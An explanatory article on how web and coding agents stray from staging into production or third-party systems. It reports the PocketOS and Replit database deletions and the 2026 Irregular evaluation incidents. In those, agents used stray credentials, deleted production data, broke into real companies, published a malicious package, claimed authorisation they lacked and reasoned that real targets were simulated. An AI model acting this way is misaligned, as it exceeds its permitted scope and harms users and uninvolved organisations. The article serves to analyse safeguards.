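# Production, staging and third-party web addresses: keeping web agents within scope on real services

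## How a web address relates to the system behind it

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on the web for someone. It opens pages, fills in forms and presses buttons, or it sends requests to web services without a visible page. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the browser-driven kind works. The software sends the content of the current page and the user's original task to a large language model. The model returns an instruction, such as clicking the button labelled "Continue". The software carries out the instruction, then repeats the process on the next page.

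A company that runs a web service usually keeps at least two versions of it, a live one for customers and a copy for testing changes, and both link to services that other companies run. An agent working on the copy is therefore often one click away from the live version or another company's website, where an order or deletion that would be harmless on the copy can cost somebody money. Preventing this requires defining the agent's scope, which is the set of systems it may touch and the actions it may take on each. The obvious way to write down a scope is as a list of web addresses, but the list is reliable only to the extent that each address reliably identifies the system behind it.

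The example throughout is a fictional shop. Its live site is at www.shop.example, its test copy is at staging.shop.example, and it takes payments through an outside company at pay.example.net.

### The parts of an address

In the address `https://staging.shop.example:8443/checkout/payment`, the scheme, `https`, names the protocol the browser should use. The host, `staging.shop.example`, leads to a machine on the network. The port, `8443`, picks out one service on that host. People rarely see a port because browsers assume 443 for `https` and 80 for `http`. The path, `/checkout/payment`, selects something within the service. Google's guidance site for web developers, web.dev, defines these parts and two groupings of them that matter more for scope.

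An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port. Browsers use it to separate one site from another. Addresses that differ only in their path have the same origin. A registrable domain is coarser. It consists of a public suffix, which is an ending under which people can register names (`com`, `com.au`), and the one label before it. The shop's two sites have different origins but the same registrable domain, shop.example. The payment provider's registrable domain is example.net.

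Some public suffixes look like ordinary company domains. GitHub gives its users names under github.io, so whatwg.github.io counts as a registrable domain, and a rule that admits everything ending in github.io admits all of those users' pages. WHATWG's *URL*, the standard that defines these terms, advises using the origin for security decisions because different programs use different versions of the suffix list. The shop has a simpler reason to use the origin, which is that a rule allowing shop.example and everything under it doesn't separate the test copy from the live site, the one distinction the shop needs.

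A program that checks web addresses has to parse them and compare the resulting hosts, because comparing addresses as plain text doesn't work well. For example, `https://staging.shop.example@pay.example.net/` leads to pay.example.net, because the text between `https://` and the @ sign is a username, an old feature that browsers now discourage. WHATWG gives the example of `exam%70le.org`, an encoded spelling of example.org, and warns about lookalikes such as "rn" for "m".

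### Production, staging and the versions in between

Production is the live version of a service, with real users, data and money. Staging is a copy on which a team tests changes before they go live. A preview deployment is a shorter-lived copy, typically one for each proposed change to the code. According to *Environments*, a documentation page from the hosting company Vercel, the platform creates a preview deployment at a new address when a developer uploads code to a branch other than the main one or opens a request to merge changes.

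A third-party service, such as the shop's payment provider, is run by someone other than the agent's user or the owner of the system the agent is working on. An external product page is any publicly reachable page of a live product, whoever owns it. The shop's kettle page at www.shop.example and the manufacturer's page for the same kettle are both examples.

A good staging copy is, by design, hard to tell apart from production by looking at it. The Twelve-Factor App's *X. Dev/prod parity*, part of a set of guidelines for building web software, recommends keeping development, staging and production as similar as possible. Under *III. Config*, from the same guidelines, the code stays the same and configuration holds what varies, such as the database the program connects to, the credentials it uses for outside services and the hostname it answers to. An agent looking at a checkout page sees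 mostly what the code produced, while the differences are in settings on the server.

That leaves the hostname as the visible clue, but a hostname is only a name that somebody chose. Vercel's *Accessing Deployments through Generated URLs* gives the patterns for the addresses that the platform creates automatically. A preview of a branch might appear at `shop-git-new-checkout-acme.vercel.app`. The production deployment also gets an address with the same ending, such as `shop-acme.vercel.app`, in addition to its public domain. The first deployment of any new Vercel project is a production deployment, even when the developer asks for a preview. A team can also check a finished production build at its generated address before releasing it. Vercel warns that such a build runs with production settings, so testing it can reach production services and data.

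A login wall doesn't reliably show whether a site is in production either. According to Vercel's page on generated addresses, they are publicly accessible by default, but according to its page on environments, new projects start behind a Vercel login. On Netlify, another hosting company, anyone with the address can open a preview unless the owner protects it. The payments company Stripe suggests that developers use a tunnelling tool to give a server on their own computer a temporary public `https` address, which makes it look like any other website from outside.

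### Where the environment is recorded

The shop records its environment in the hostname. Another team might use the port, with the live version on 443 and the test version on 8443 of the same host. Bubble, a service for building apps without writing code, uses the path. A user in the forum thread *Stripe webhook endpoint* asked how to adapt a test address containing `/version-test/` for the live app, and the whole answer was to remove "version-test". The two versions in that thread share an origin, so a rule based on origins cannot separate them.

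Payment providers often leave the environment out of the address. According to Stripe's *API Reference*, the API key, a string of characters that a program sends to identify itself, determines whether a request runs in live mode or in a sandbox. Stripe's *Sandboxes* defines a sandbox as an isolated test environment; card networks do not process the payments made in it. The key's prefix shows which environment the key is for. Stripe's *API keys* lists the prefixes `pk_test_`, `rk_test_` and `sk_test_` for sandbox keys and `pk_live_`, `rk_live_` and `sk_live_` for live keys, where the first letter distinguishes publishable, restricted and secret keys. Developers can safely put a publishable key in the code of a web page, so an agent that can read the source of a checkout page may be able to find the key's prefix there, which is one of the few reliable signs of the environment that an agent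 can get from outside.

The account mode shown in Stripe's control panel is a weaker sign. Stripe's *Testing use cases* notes that switching the panel to a sandbox does not change how the shop's code behaves, since that depends on the keys the code uses. Every account also has an older "test mode" sandbox that shares some settings with live mode, so an agent that changes a setting there may also change the live business.

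Sometimes development and production addresses differ only in a resource identifier. Replit, a platform on which an AI agent builds and publishes apps, gives each app a development database and a production database, and the app reads the address of either one from a variable named `DATABASE_URL`. To check which database an app uses, Replit tells its customers to compare the endpoint ID in the value, a string beginning with `ep-`. Another variable, `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT`, can be misleading. It describes Replit's own platform rather than the customer's app, so the command line of a Replit workspace can show `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` while the workspace uses the development database.

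Software that infers the environment from the web address can get it wrong. WooCommerce Subscriptions, a widely used shop extension that collects recurring payments, stores the address at which the owner first activated it and treats that address as the live site. If the address later changes, the extension treats the site as a staging copy and switches off automatic payments. WooCommerce's *How Subscriptions Handles Staging Sites and Migrations* describes several ways this fails. If an owner first activates the extension on the staging site, it runs in live mode there. If an owner moves the shop to a new server under the same domain, both copies take real payments until someone shuts down the old one. A live shop that answers both with and without "www" can skip real renewals because the extension mistakes one of its two addresses for a copy. WPML, which makes translation software, documents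 the same false alarm for shops that use one domain per language. The extension mistakes staging sites for live ones and live sites for staging even with full access to its own site's configuration, and an agent visiting from outside has less information.

### The checkout test

Suppose a developer at the shop gives an agent one instruction, to test the checkout at staging.shop.example. The agent puts a kettle in the basket. The team built the staging copy from the live shop's content, so the product description contains an absolute link, which includes the full host name, to www.shop.example. (A relative link such as `/cart` would have stayed on staging.) When the agent presses "Sign in", the server responds with a redirect, which sends the browser to a login service at login.example.org. The payment step uses a frame to display a page from pay.example.net inside the current page. The order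 summary links to the manufacturer's page at www.supplier.example.

| Address and how the agent meets it | Owner | Environment | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| staging.shop.example, the starting point | The shop | Staging | Yes | Yes, with test data, if the copy has no live connections |
| www.shop.example, through an absolute link | The shop | Production | Harmless on public pages, though the task does not call for it | No; an order here is a real order |
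| login.example.org, through a redirect | A login company | A live service, perhaps with a separate test account area | Yes, as far as signing in requires | Only signing in, with a test account |
| pay.example.net, in a frame | The payment provider | Test or live mode; the address does not show which | Yes | Only in confirmed test mode, with a test card |
| www.supplier.example, through a link | The supplier | Production (an external product page) | Acceptable as an ordinary visitor, though the task does not call for it | No |

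These verdicts follow from the developer's one sentence and a reasonable guess at what it meant. If the developer had written "compare our staging prices with the live site" instead, the verdict in the second row would change. The fourth row is awkward because the task requires the agent to type something into another company's system while the address bar still shows staging.shop.example. That system is loaded in a frame, which doesn't change the address of the page around it.

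### How a test copy reaches real customers

The first row has a condition attached, that the copy has no live connections, and real staging sites often fail it.

Shared databases have done the most conspicuous damage. In July 2025 Replit's AI agent deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, that held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr says it had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change code. It had also assumed that the preview and development databases were separate, but heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit then used the same database for preview, testing and production. The loss was smaller than it first looked, because the app was a demo, though with real data, and a backup turned out to exist. Replit has since separated the development and production databases and bars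 its agent from modifying the production one, but changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still carry over when the customer publishes the app. A related fault lasted longer. When a customer copied an app on Replit's older system, the copy kept the original's database address, so both apps wrote to the same data. Replit shut down the last of those shared databases on June 8, 2026.

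Copying a site also copies its credentials. If someone sets up staging.shop.example by importing the live site's settings and leaves in an `sk_live_` payment key, the test checkout charges real cards despite the "staging" in its address. For this reason, Vercel tells customers who import settings from another environment to review the values. AccessAlly's *How to Prevent Duplicate Payment Charges while using a Staging Site* describes a membership plugin that cannot distinguish a live site from a copy, so a duplicated site collects the same subscription payments a second time.

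A staging site can email real customers if its database was copied from production. WooCommerce Subscriptions holds back its own emails in staging mode, but the shop's other software may keep sending them. Stripe is stricter by default and emails customers from a sandbox only when someone sends an invoice or receipt by hand.

Webhooks are automatic messages that one service sends to an address at another when something happens, such as a completed payment. Stripe Connect is a product for platforms that handle payments for other businesses. When such a business has connected its account in both live and test mode, test events go to both the live and the test address, according to Stripe's *Connect account webhook configurations*. An agent that makes a test payment on staging can therefore trigger a message to the live system without leaving staging, and the live system's code has to check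 a field called `livemode` before it ships an order.

### What the agent perceives, and where it runs

Shapira and colleagues classify agents by their input. Some read the DOM, the browser's structured representation of the page, so they can identify buttons and links exactly but may miss anything inside an image. Others use text recognition on screenshots, and hybrids do both. The input affects which signs of scope an agent can detect. A "STAGING" banner drawn as an image is visible in a screenshot but may be missing from the DOM. A link's destination is in the DOM before anyone clicks, but a screenshot may show only the link's text. The address bar is outside the page, so the model receives the current address only if the agent's developers chose to include it.

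Text on a page is poor evidence of where the agent is, since anyone who can post a comment can add text to it. Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it and wrongly follow it as an instruction. *Mind the Web* includes examples such as phrases announcing that the current version of a website is deprecated, and fake system notes recommending a new address. Attacks of this general kind succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of attempts against four agents from mid-2025, depending on the harmful action.

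What an agent can access when it leaves its intended scope depends on where it runs. An extension in the user's own browser can use the user's open sessions. If the developer is logged in to the shop as an administrator, the absolute link to www.shop.example takes the agent to the live site with administrator rights. An agent that starts a clean local browser arrives there as an anonymous visitor, but it can still read files on the developer's machine, which sometimes include live keys. A remote browser in an isolated environment starts with neither the open sessions nor the local files. However, OpenAI's Operator, one of the agents in the study, let users enter credentials during a session and could keep them for later sessions.

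### Address, owner and permission

A program can determine exactly what an address is by parsing it, but identifying who owns the system behind it takes records and inference. The registrable domain helps with the shop's two sites but is misleading for hosted ones, because sites under vercel.app mostly have unrelated owners, and the shop's own preview may be hosted there too.

Who owns a web address does not settle whether an agent is authorised to act there. The shop's developer would not want forty test orders on www.shop.example, even though the shop owns it, but the agent's job does include entering a test card at pay.example.net, which the shop does not own. Much depends on whether the agent only reads or also sends state-changing requests, which alter something on the server. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy between origins, but it restricts scripts on web pages and does not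 stop an agent from reading one site and then typing into another, as a person could.

Permission therefore has to come from someone entitled to give it, and it must cover the action as well as the address. Stripe, for example, lets a business tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent. A designated reviewer must then approve sensitive actions before they take effect. The default rules cover payouts, refunds and changes to the account's configuration. If an agent with such a key sends a refund request to the correct address, in live mode, on its employer's account, no money moves until the reviewer approves it.

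## A staging task that deleted production data: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent working on the company's staging copy deleted the production database. It did so with one request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, using a credential that covered production as well as staging. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent contacted the live product's own address.

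### One request to the hosting company

The agent was the one built into Cursor, a code editor, and it was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes a routine staging task in which the agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for the storage attached to a service.

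To do that, the agent needed an API token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains with Railway's command-line program. The agent used it in a request to `https://backboard.railway.app/graphql/v2`, with the instruction `volumeDelete` and a volume ID beginning `3d2c42fb` in the body. Railway's system carried out the instruction at once, and by Crane's count the deletion took nine seconds.

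The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so deleting it removed them too, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe kept billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

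Particle News' *AI agent wipes PocketOS database and backups in 9 seconds* reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. In Crane's post, that is how long Railway had been unable to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were already working again from the old backup, with large gaps.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the database and that PocketOS was running with all its data. He explained that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" off site for every customer, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the control panel. He did not say which copy Railway used or when the recovery finished.

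A customer could not have counted on this. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) had asked for help on Railway's support forum after using the same API call on the wrong one of two volumes and deleting production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread closed automatically some weeks later with no sign that the data had been recovered.

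### Why the address gave no protection

Railway's *Public API* documents a single endpoint, which also powers the company's own dashboard. If the fictional shop hosted its two sites with Railway, requests about the staging database and the live one would go to the same address. An allowlist that allowed Railway for staging work would also allow it for production.

Checking the full path would not have helped either, because the API uses GraphQL, which puts the operation in the body of the request. Reading a list of volumes and deleting one are both POST requests to `/graphql/v2`. Only a rule that examined the request body could have distinguished them.

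At Railway, where a request can act depends mainly on its token. An account token reaches everything its owner can reach, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches a single environment in one project. Abdelwahab identified the token in this case as an account token, the broadest kind, and pointed out that narrower ones existed. Railway's *Public API Reference* already listed the three types in August 2025 and warned customers not to share account tokens. Crane therefore overstated the problem when he wrote that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token was "effectively root", meaning that it had unlimited rights. But he was right that he could not have made a token for domain changes only, because the types limit which resources a token covers, not which operations it permits. Abdelwahab also conceded that the token page did not make the choice obvious.

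The volume ID did not show which environment the volume was in. In Railway's data model, a volume can have an instance in each of several environments, and Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* defines a volume instance as a "volume in a specific environment". But the `volumeDelete` instruction takes a volume ID and no environment ID. The source code of Railway's command-line program, in a version from June 2026, shows that the program sends both IDs when it attaches or detaches a volume. When it deletes one, it shows the user the volumes in the chosen environment but then sends only the volume ID.

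Staging and production at PocketOS may have used two instances of one volume, so that a deletion meant for staging removed both, or the volumes may have been separate and the agent used the wrong ID. The first is plausible. In an earlier support thread, *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, the user mattijsdp got Railway to restore a behaviour in which creating a volume also creates an instance of it in every environment. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News also concluded from Crane's post that the two environments shared the volume. However, Abdelwahab wrote only of "a production volume", and Railway's account does not settle the point.

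### What rests on Crane's word, and on the agent's

Railway's account confirms the request, the token stored on the user's machine, the token's reach and the immediate deletion. The rest comes from Crane, including the staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's purpose, the nine seconds and the safety rules PocketOS had given the agent.

Hacker News commenters quoted a post in which Crane wrote that the agent had been in "plan mode". Crane says Cursor markets this mode as read-only until the user approves a plan, so a deletion in plan mode would mean that Cursor had failed to enforce its own restriction. He also reports that a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug of this kind in December 2025. But he does not say in his long account of the incident which mode the agent was in, and some of the commenters did not believe him.

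The most widely repeated part of the story is the agent's "confession". After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent quoted an instruction never to guess, then said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether environments shared the volume ID, and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record".

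The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it made the request. A model asked to explain itself generates text that fits the conversation so far, which by then included the safety rules, the disastrous result and an unhappy user. Admitting to a careless assumption fits that conversation whether or not such an assumption led to the request. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, advised readers to be skeptical of the details for much the same reason. The reply also overstates the agent's guilt. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, and the agent extended that rule to a hosting company's storage only afterwards.

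Some Hacker News commenters defended explanations of this kind. One claimed that they match independent analyses more often than chance, and another noted that the reasoning a model writes while it works can remain available to it later in the session. Both may be right, but that is a reason to examine the text from before the deletion. Crane published the command and the apology, but a log of the session would also show whether the agent listed the volumes first and which environment the list gave for the one it deleted.

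### The Replit case

In the closest precedent, Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's agent did not have to look for a credential, because it was already connected to the shared database. Only SaaStr's instructions protected the data. PocketOS also had written instructions, and they failed in both cases, but two well-publicised failures are not enough to estimate how often agents ignore such instructions.

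Replit later separated the development and production databases, which in effect restricts the agent's credentials to one environment. An agent that misunderstands a task or ignores a freeze can still wreck the development data, but it cannot reach the live records through its connection.

### Which change would have stopped it

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Most of the Hacker News commenters blamed Crane, for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it and for having no backup elsewhere. Abdelwahab placed much of the blame on the agent, for deleting data while working on an unrelated task, but accepted that Railway's API should have made the deletion reversible.

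Each of these has some merit. A more careful model would have stopped and asked. But antjanlaban made much the same mistake eleven days earlier, apparently by hand, so the danger existed even without an AI model. It's more useful to ask what difference each proposed safeguard would have made that Friday afternoon.

**A token bound to one environment** might have prevented the deletion, but only if that environment was staging. Crane made his token to manage custom domains, which are the addresses where customers find a service, so he would probably have needed one bound to production. The agent could then have found that token and deleted the production volume anyway. A token bound to staging should have blocked the deletion if the two environments had separate volumes. If they shared one, the outcome would have depended on how Railway checks permission for a deletion that affects both, and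 one commenter suspected that access to staging would have been enough. A token that permitted only domain changes would have prevented the deletion in either case, but Railway didn't offer one. PocketOS could also have prevented it by keeping the token out of any file the agent could read.

Railway now offers agents a connection that leaves no token on disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and the tokens expire quickly. This connection would have removed the stray credential, but it might not have separated staging from production, because a Railway project can contain both.

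**A confirmation step** helps only if someone other than the agent confirms. Crane complained that the API never asked anyone to type "DELETE". Several commenters answered that an agent would have typed it, or made a second API call if the deletion required two. Railway's command-line program asks before deleting a volume, but when a script runs it with nobody there to answer, it stops with an error message that recommends adding `--yes` to skip the question, which an agent could do itself. For accounts with two-factor login, the program also requires a one-time code, which an agent would find harder to supply. An agent that writes its own request to the API, as this one did, bypasses both checks.

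Crane's proposal was better than his complaint. He wanted approval to go through a separate channel, such as a text message or an email, so that the agent could not complete it by itself. This would probably have stopped the deletion if the message had named the production database, but a person asked only to approve a `volumeDelete` for `3d2c42fb` during a staging task might well have agreed. One commenter described building APIs that first return a list of everything a deletion would remove, along with a one-time code for going ahead. A human reviewer could use a list like that to decide whether to approve the deletion.

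**Separate backups** would have greatly reduced the data loss, though they would not have prevented the deletion. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that volume backups do not protect against deleting the volume itself, and recommends exporting copies of the database elsewhere. The guide's example makes a copy every day at 03:00 UTC. On that schedule, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings instead of facing a three-month gap. This was also the only safeguard PocketOS could have fully set up without changes by Railway or Cursor. The copies would also need to be stored where the token could not be used to delete them. The guide suggests either a Railway storage bucket or a store outside Railway, but only the second is clearly separate from what an agent with an account token can access.

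**Delayed deletion** would have made the deletion reversible, though it would not have blocked the request either. It depends less on the disputed facts than the other safeguards do, because it works whether or not the environments shared a volume, and whatever led the agent to act. Railway already delayed deletions made through the dashboard by 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel them, but the API call skipped the delay. An earlier post by Abdelwahab describes the program behind the delay, which works on a volume instance and therefore on one environment at a time. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the removal of the backups.

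Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have been more than enough. It may be too short for data that nobody looks at every day. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is gone by Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen, unless someone reads the email Railway sends with a restore link. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect against an agent that logs in to the database and deletes its tables. For that, Railway's guide recommends continuous archiving, which lets a customer restore the database to a chosen moment.

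The delay has confused some customers. In August 2026, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions appeared to succeed but had no effect. Because the volume was still listed, meirelon had kept repeating them. An agent could easily draw the same conclusion and look for another way to delete the data. The API's reply should therefore include the fact that the deletion is scheduled and when it will take effect.

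## A fictional company with a real domain: the Irregular evaluations of 2026

The agent at PocketOS deleted real data while doing routine work. By contrast, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks before their developers release them, told its agents to break into the systems of fictional companies. In 2026 a few of these agents broke into real organisations instead. Irregular's test machines were connected to the internet when they should not have been, and the name of one fictional company matched a real domain.

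### The exercise and the open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of data, the flag, on a target system. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt gave the model a fictional scenario and described its environment as a simulation without internet access. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to released models to prevent misuse, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

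The sentence about internet access was false. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection until July.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a medium-sized company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that such a name doesn't belong to a real business or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain that matched it.

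Anthropic says the prompts put no limits on where the model could look for the flag, while Irregular says its instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses. Both accounts can be true, because giving an agent an address to start from doesn't forbid it from going elsewhere. Similarly, an agent instructed to test the checkout at staging.shop.example has to work out for itself that www.shop.example is off limits.

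### Seven runs in four incidents

Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Six of them, which it grouped into three incidents, had resulted in unauthorised access to a real organisation. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions.

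In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company with the matching name. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the real one. Across the four runs, the model exploited basic weaknesses to obtain credentials and reach a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the closely studied run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted a user's account.

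The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. A document inside the exercise had instructions for a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 published a harmful package under that name. PyPI removed it within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the vendor's database.

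In the third incident, an internal research model lost its target because the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model looked for other targets, scanned roughly 9,000 and broke into one company's application, again by exploiting basic weaknesses.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, added a fourth incident, from January. The July search had missed a batch of transcripts. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work. It then found a third party's machine, got in with a password from a file on it, and read one person's personal information.

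After that discovery, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It first searched them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that such incidents were rare, although the second stage relied on a Claude model to judge severity.

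### The same environment at OpenAI and Meta

Other developers had used the same tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had also mistaken a real website for the fictional target, because the invented name matched the site's domain. The model exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for operating the site. The same post covered a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left the internet connection open.

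A day later, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular and, in a statement that The News quoted, compared it to the cases at other developers. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about Meta's own part in the incident, including how it contains its models and who authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

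Irregular says the later disclosures all concern the issue that Anthropic made public on July 30, and that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario. This fits OpenAI's account but not Anthropic's, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario and only one depended on a company's name. Irregular's post is mainly about that incident and contains little about the package or the target that shut down.

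Several agents may have attacked the same real company, and the accounts some left behind could look to others like evidence that the company was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the company's system with addresses such as ctf@example.com ("CTF" stands for "capture the flag"), and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them. Late in the run, the model reasoned that the exercise's creator had added a user to the database to serve as the flag, and considered whether it was one of the users on its list.

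### Signs that the target was real

In the first three incidents, every model saw evidence that it had left the exercise. Opus 4.7 accepted the evidence and continued, Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the research model eventually stopped.

To find out why, Anthropic paused the recorded runs at various points and questioned the models. It also edited the recordings, for example by adding a clue, and let the model continue from there to see whether its actions changed. These replays are artificial because another model made up some of the replies from outside systems, and the model being tested inherited everything it had already done in the original run. Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and answers more, since researchers have more experience interpreting them, but the replays have the advantage of not depending on a model's account of itself.

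When asked whether the company it was attacking was real, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89 percent of the time. It also claimed to have authorisation 75 percent of the time, on the grounds that the company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise's network. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real production system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

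The replays support the same conclusion. In the unedited version, the model went on to use the real site in about 69 percent of replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old lowered this only to 67 percent. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 percent, nearly all of it read-only, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. More proof that the site was real would not have helped, because Opus 4.7 already believed that and needed instead to understand that nobody had given it permission.

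Mythos 5 had the opposite problem. Early in its run it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and wrong. It then decided that the internet around it was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026 and partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates on its connections. The certificates were genuine. To open a PyPI account, it looked for an email provider, then a phone number, then money to pay for the number. Anthropic comments that a human participant would probably have realised long before this that the exercise was over.

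The model could interpret the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the history, they judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the run, it had clearly described only 1 percent as real. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, stronger clues raised how often it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it continued just as often as before. Only a line stating that the host was live on the public internet made it give up that route, and in 22 percent of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

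The research model used about 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped, which would fit more advanced models behaving better. It also warned that this was not a controlled comparison, because the models had worked on different exercises and seen different evidence. The results therefore could not show which model was more careful.

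The warning was necessary. When Anthropic replayed the research model from the moment of its decision, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts. It never stopped when a fictional company's name replaced the real one. So the real name mattered, but it was mostly luck that the model stopped in the original run.

Anthropic's more recent models did better in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because the software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that dismissed its surroundings as a simulation was correct in this exercise.

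### Whose failure it was

Anthropic first judged these to be closer to operational failures than model failures, because its prompt had told the models something false and they had, "arguably reasonably", believed it. In September it partly withdrew this judgment, having found recklessness in pursuit of the flag and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

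The change was technical, but it also embarrassed Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic had given Congress the operational explanation in a letter and later had to walk it back.

Irregular sees nothing particularly notable in any model's capabilities or behaviour. It says that most leading models could have broken into the real site because it lacked several common protections, and that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

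A site's weak security explains why an attack succeeded, but not why an agent attacked a site that nobody had assigned to it. The low incident rate is probably accurate. Anthropic's July count comes to about one run in 23,500, although it covers more than Irregular's tests. But an average over all runs includes many in which the agent had a working target and no reason to look elsewhere. In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to outside systems after it had lost its target or failed against it for a long time. To predict how often this will happen, evaluators need the rate for runs in which something has gone wrong, which the simulated exercise suggests could be far higher.

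Critics have mostly objected to the open internet connection. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that keeping models off the internet during testing was a matter of "basic control measures". CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular claims to have fixed the problems but has given few details of how it did so.

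The criticism is fair, and Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened on properly isolated machines. But poor isolation doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour, and a web agent working on a staging site usually has internet access, so it can't rely on isolation. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. That seems right for break-ins, but it is less reassuring about the underlying tendency to treat whatever is reachable as part of the task.

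An outside judgement may come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It agreed in September to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees. Two other METR publications from the same autumn are easy to confuse with that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. A November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Nearly all the detailed evidence so far therefore comes from Anthropic and Irregular, and both have an interest in where the blame falls.

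### Rechecking, reserving and owning names

Irregular proposes to recheck its invented names before each run, because people constantly register new domains. This would catch a company that appeared after Irregular had designed the exercise. It would help less with a domain that the first check missed, unless the check improves. The check would also have to look for near matches. Anthropic called the real and fictional names "nearly identical" in its September assessment, and Irregular reports that one model strayed to a different site with a somewhat similar name.

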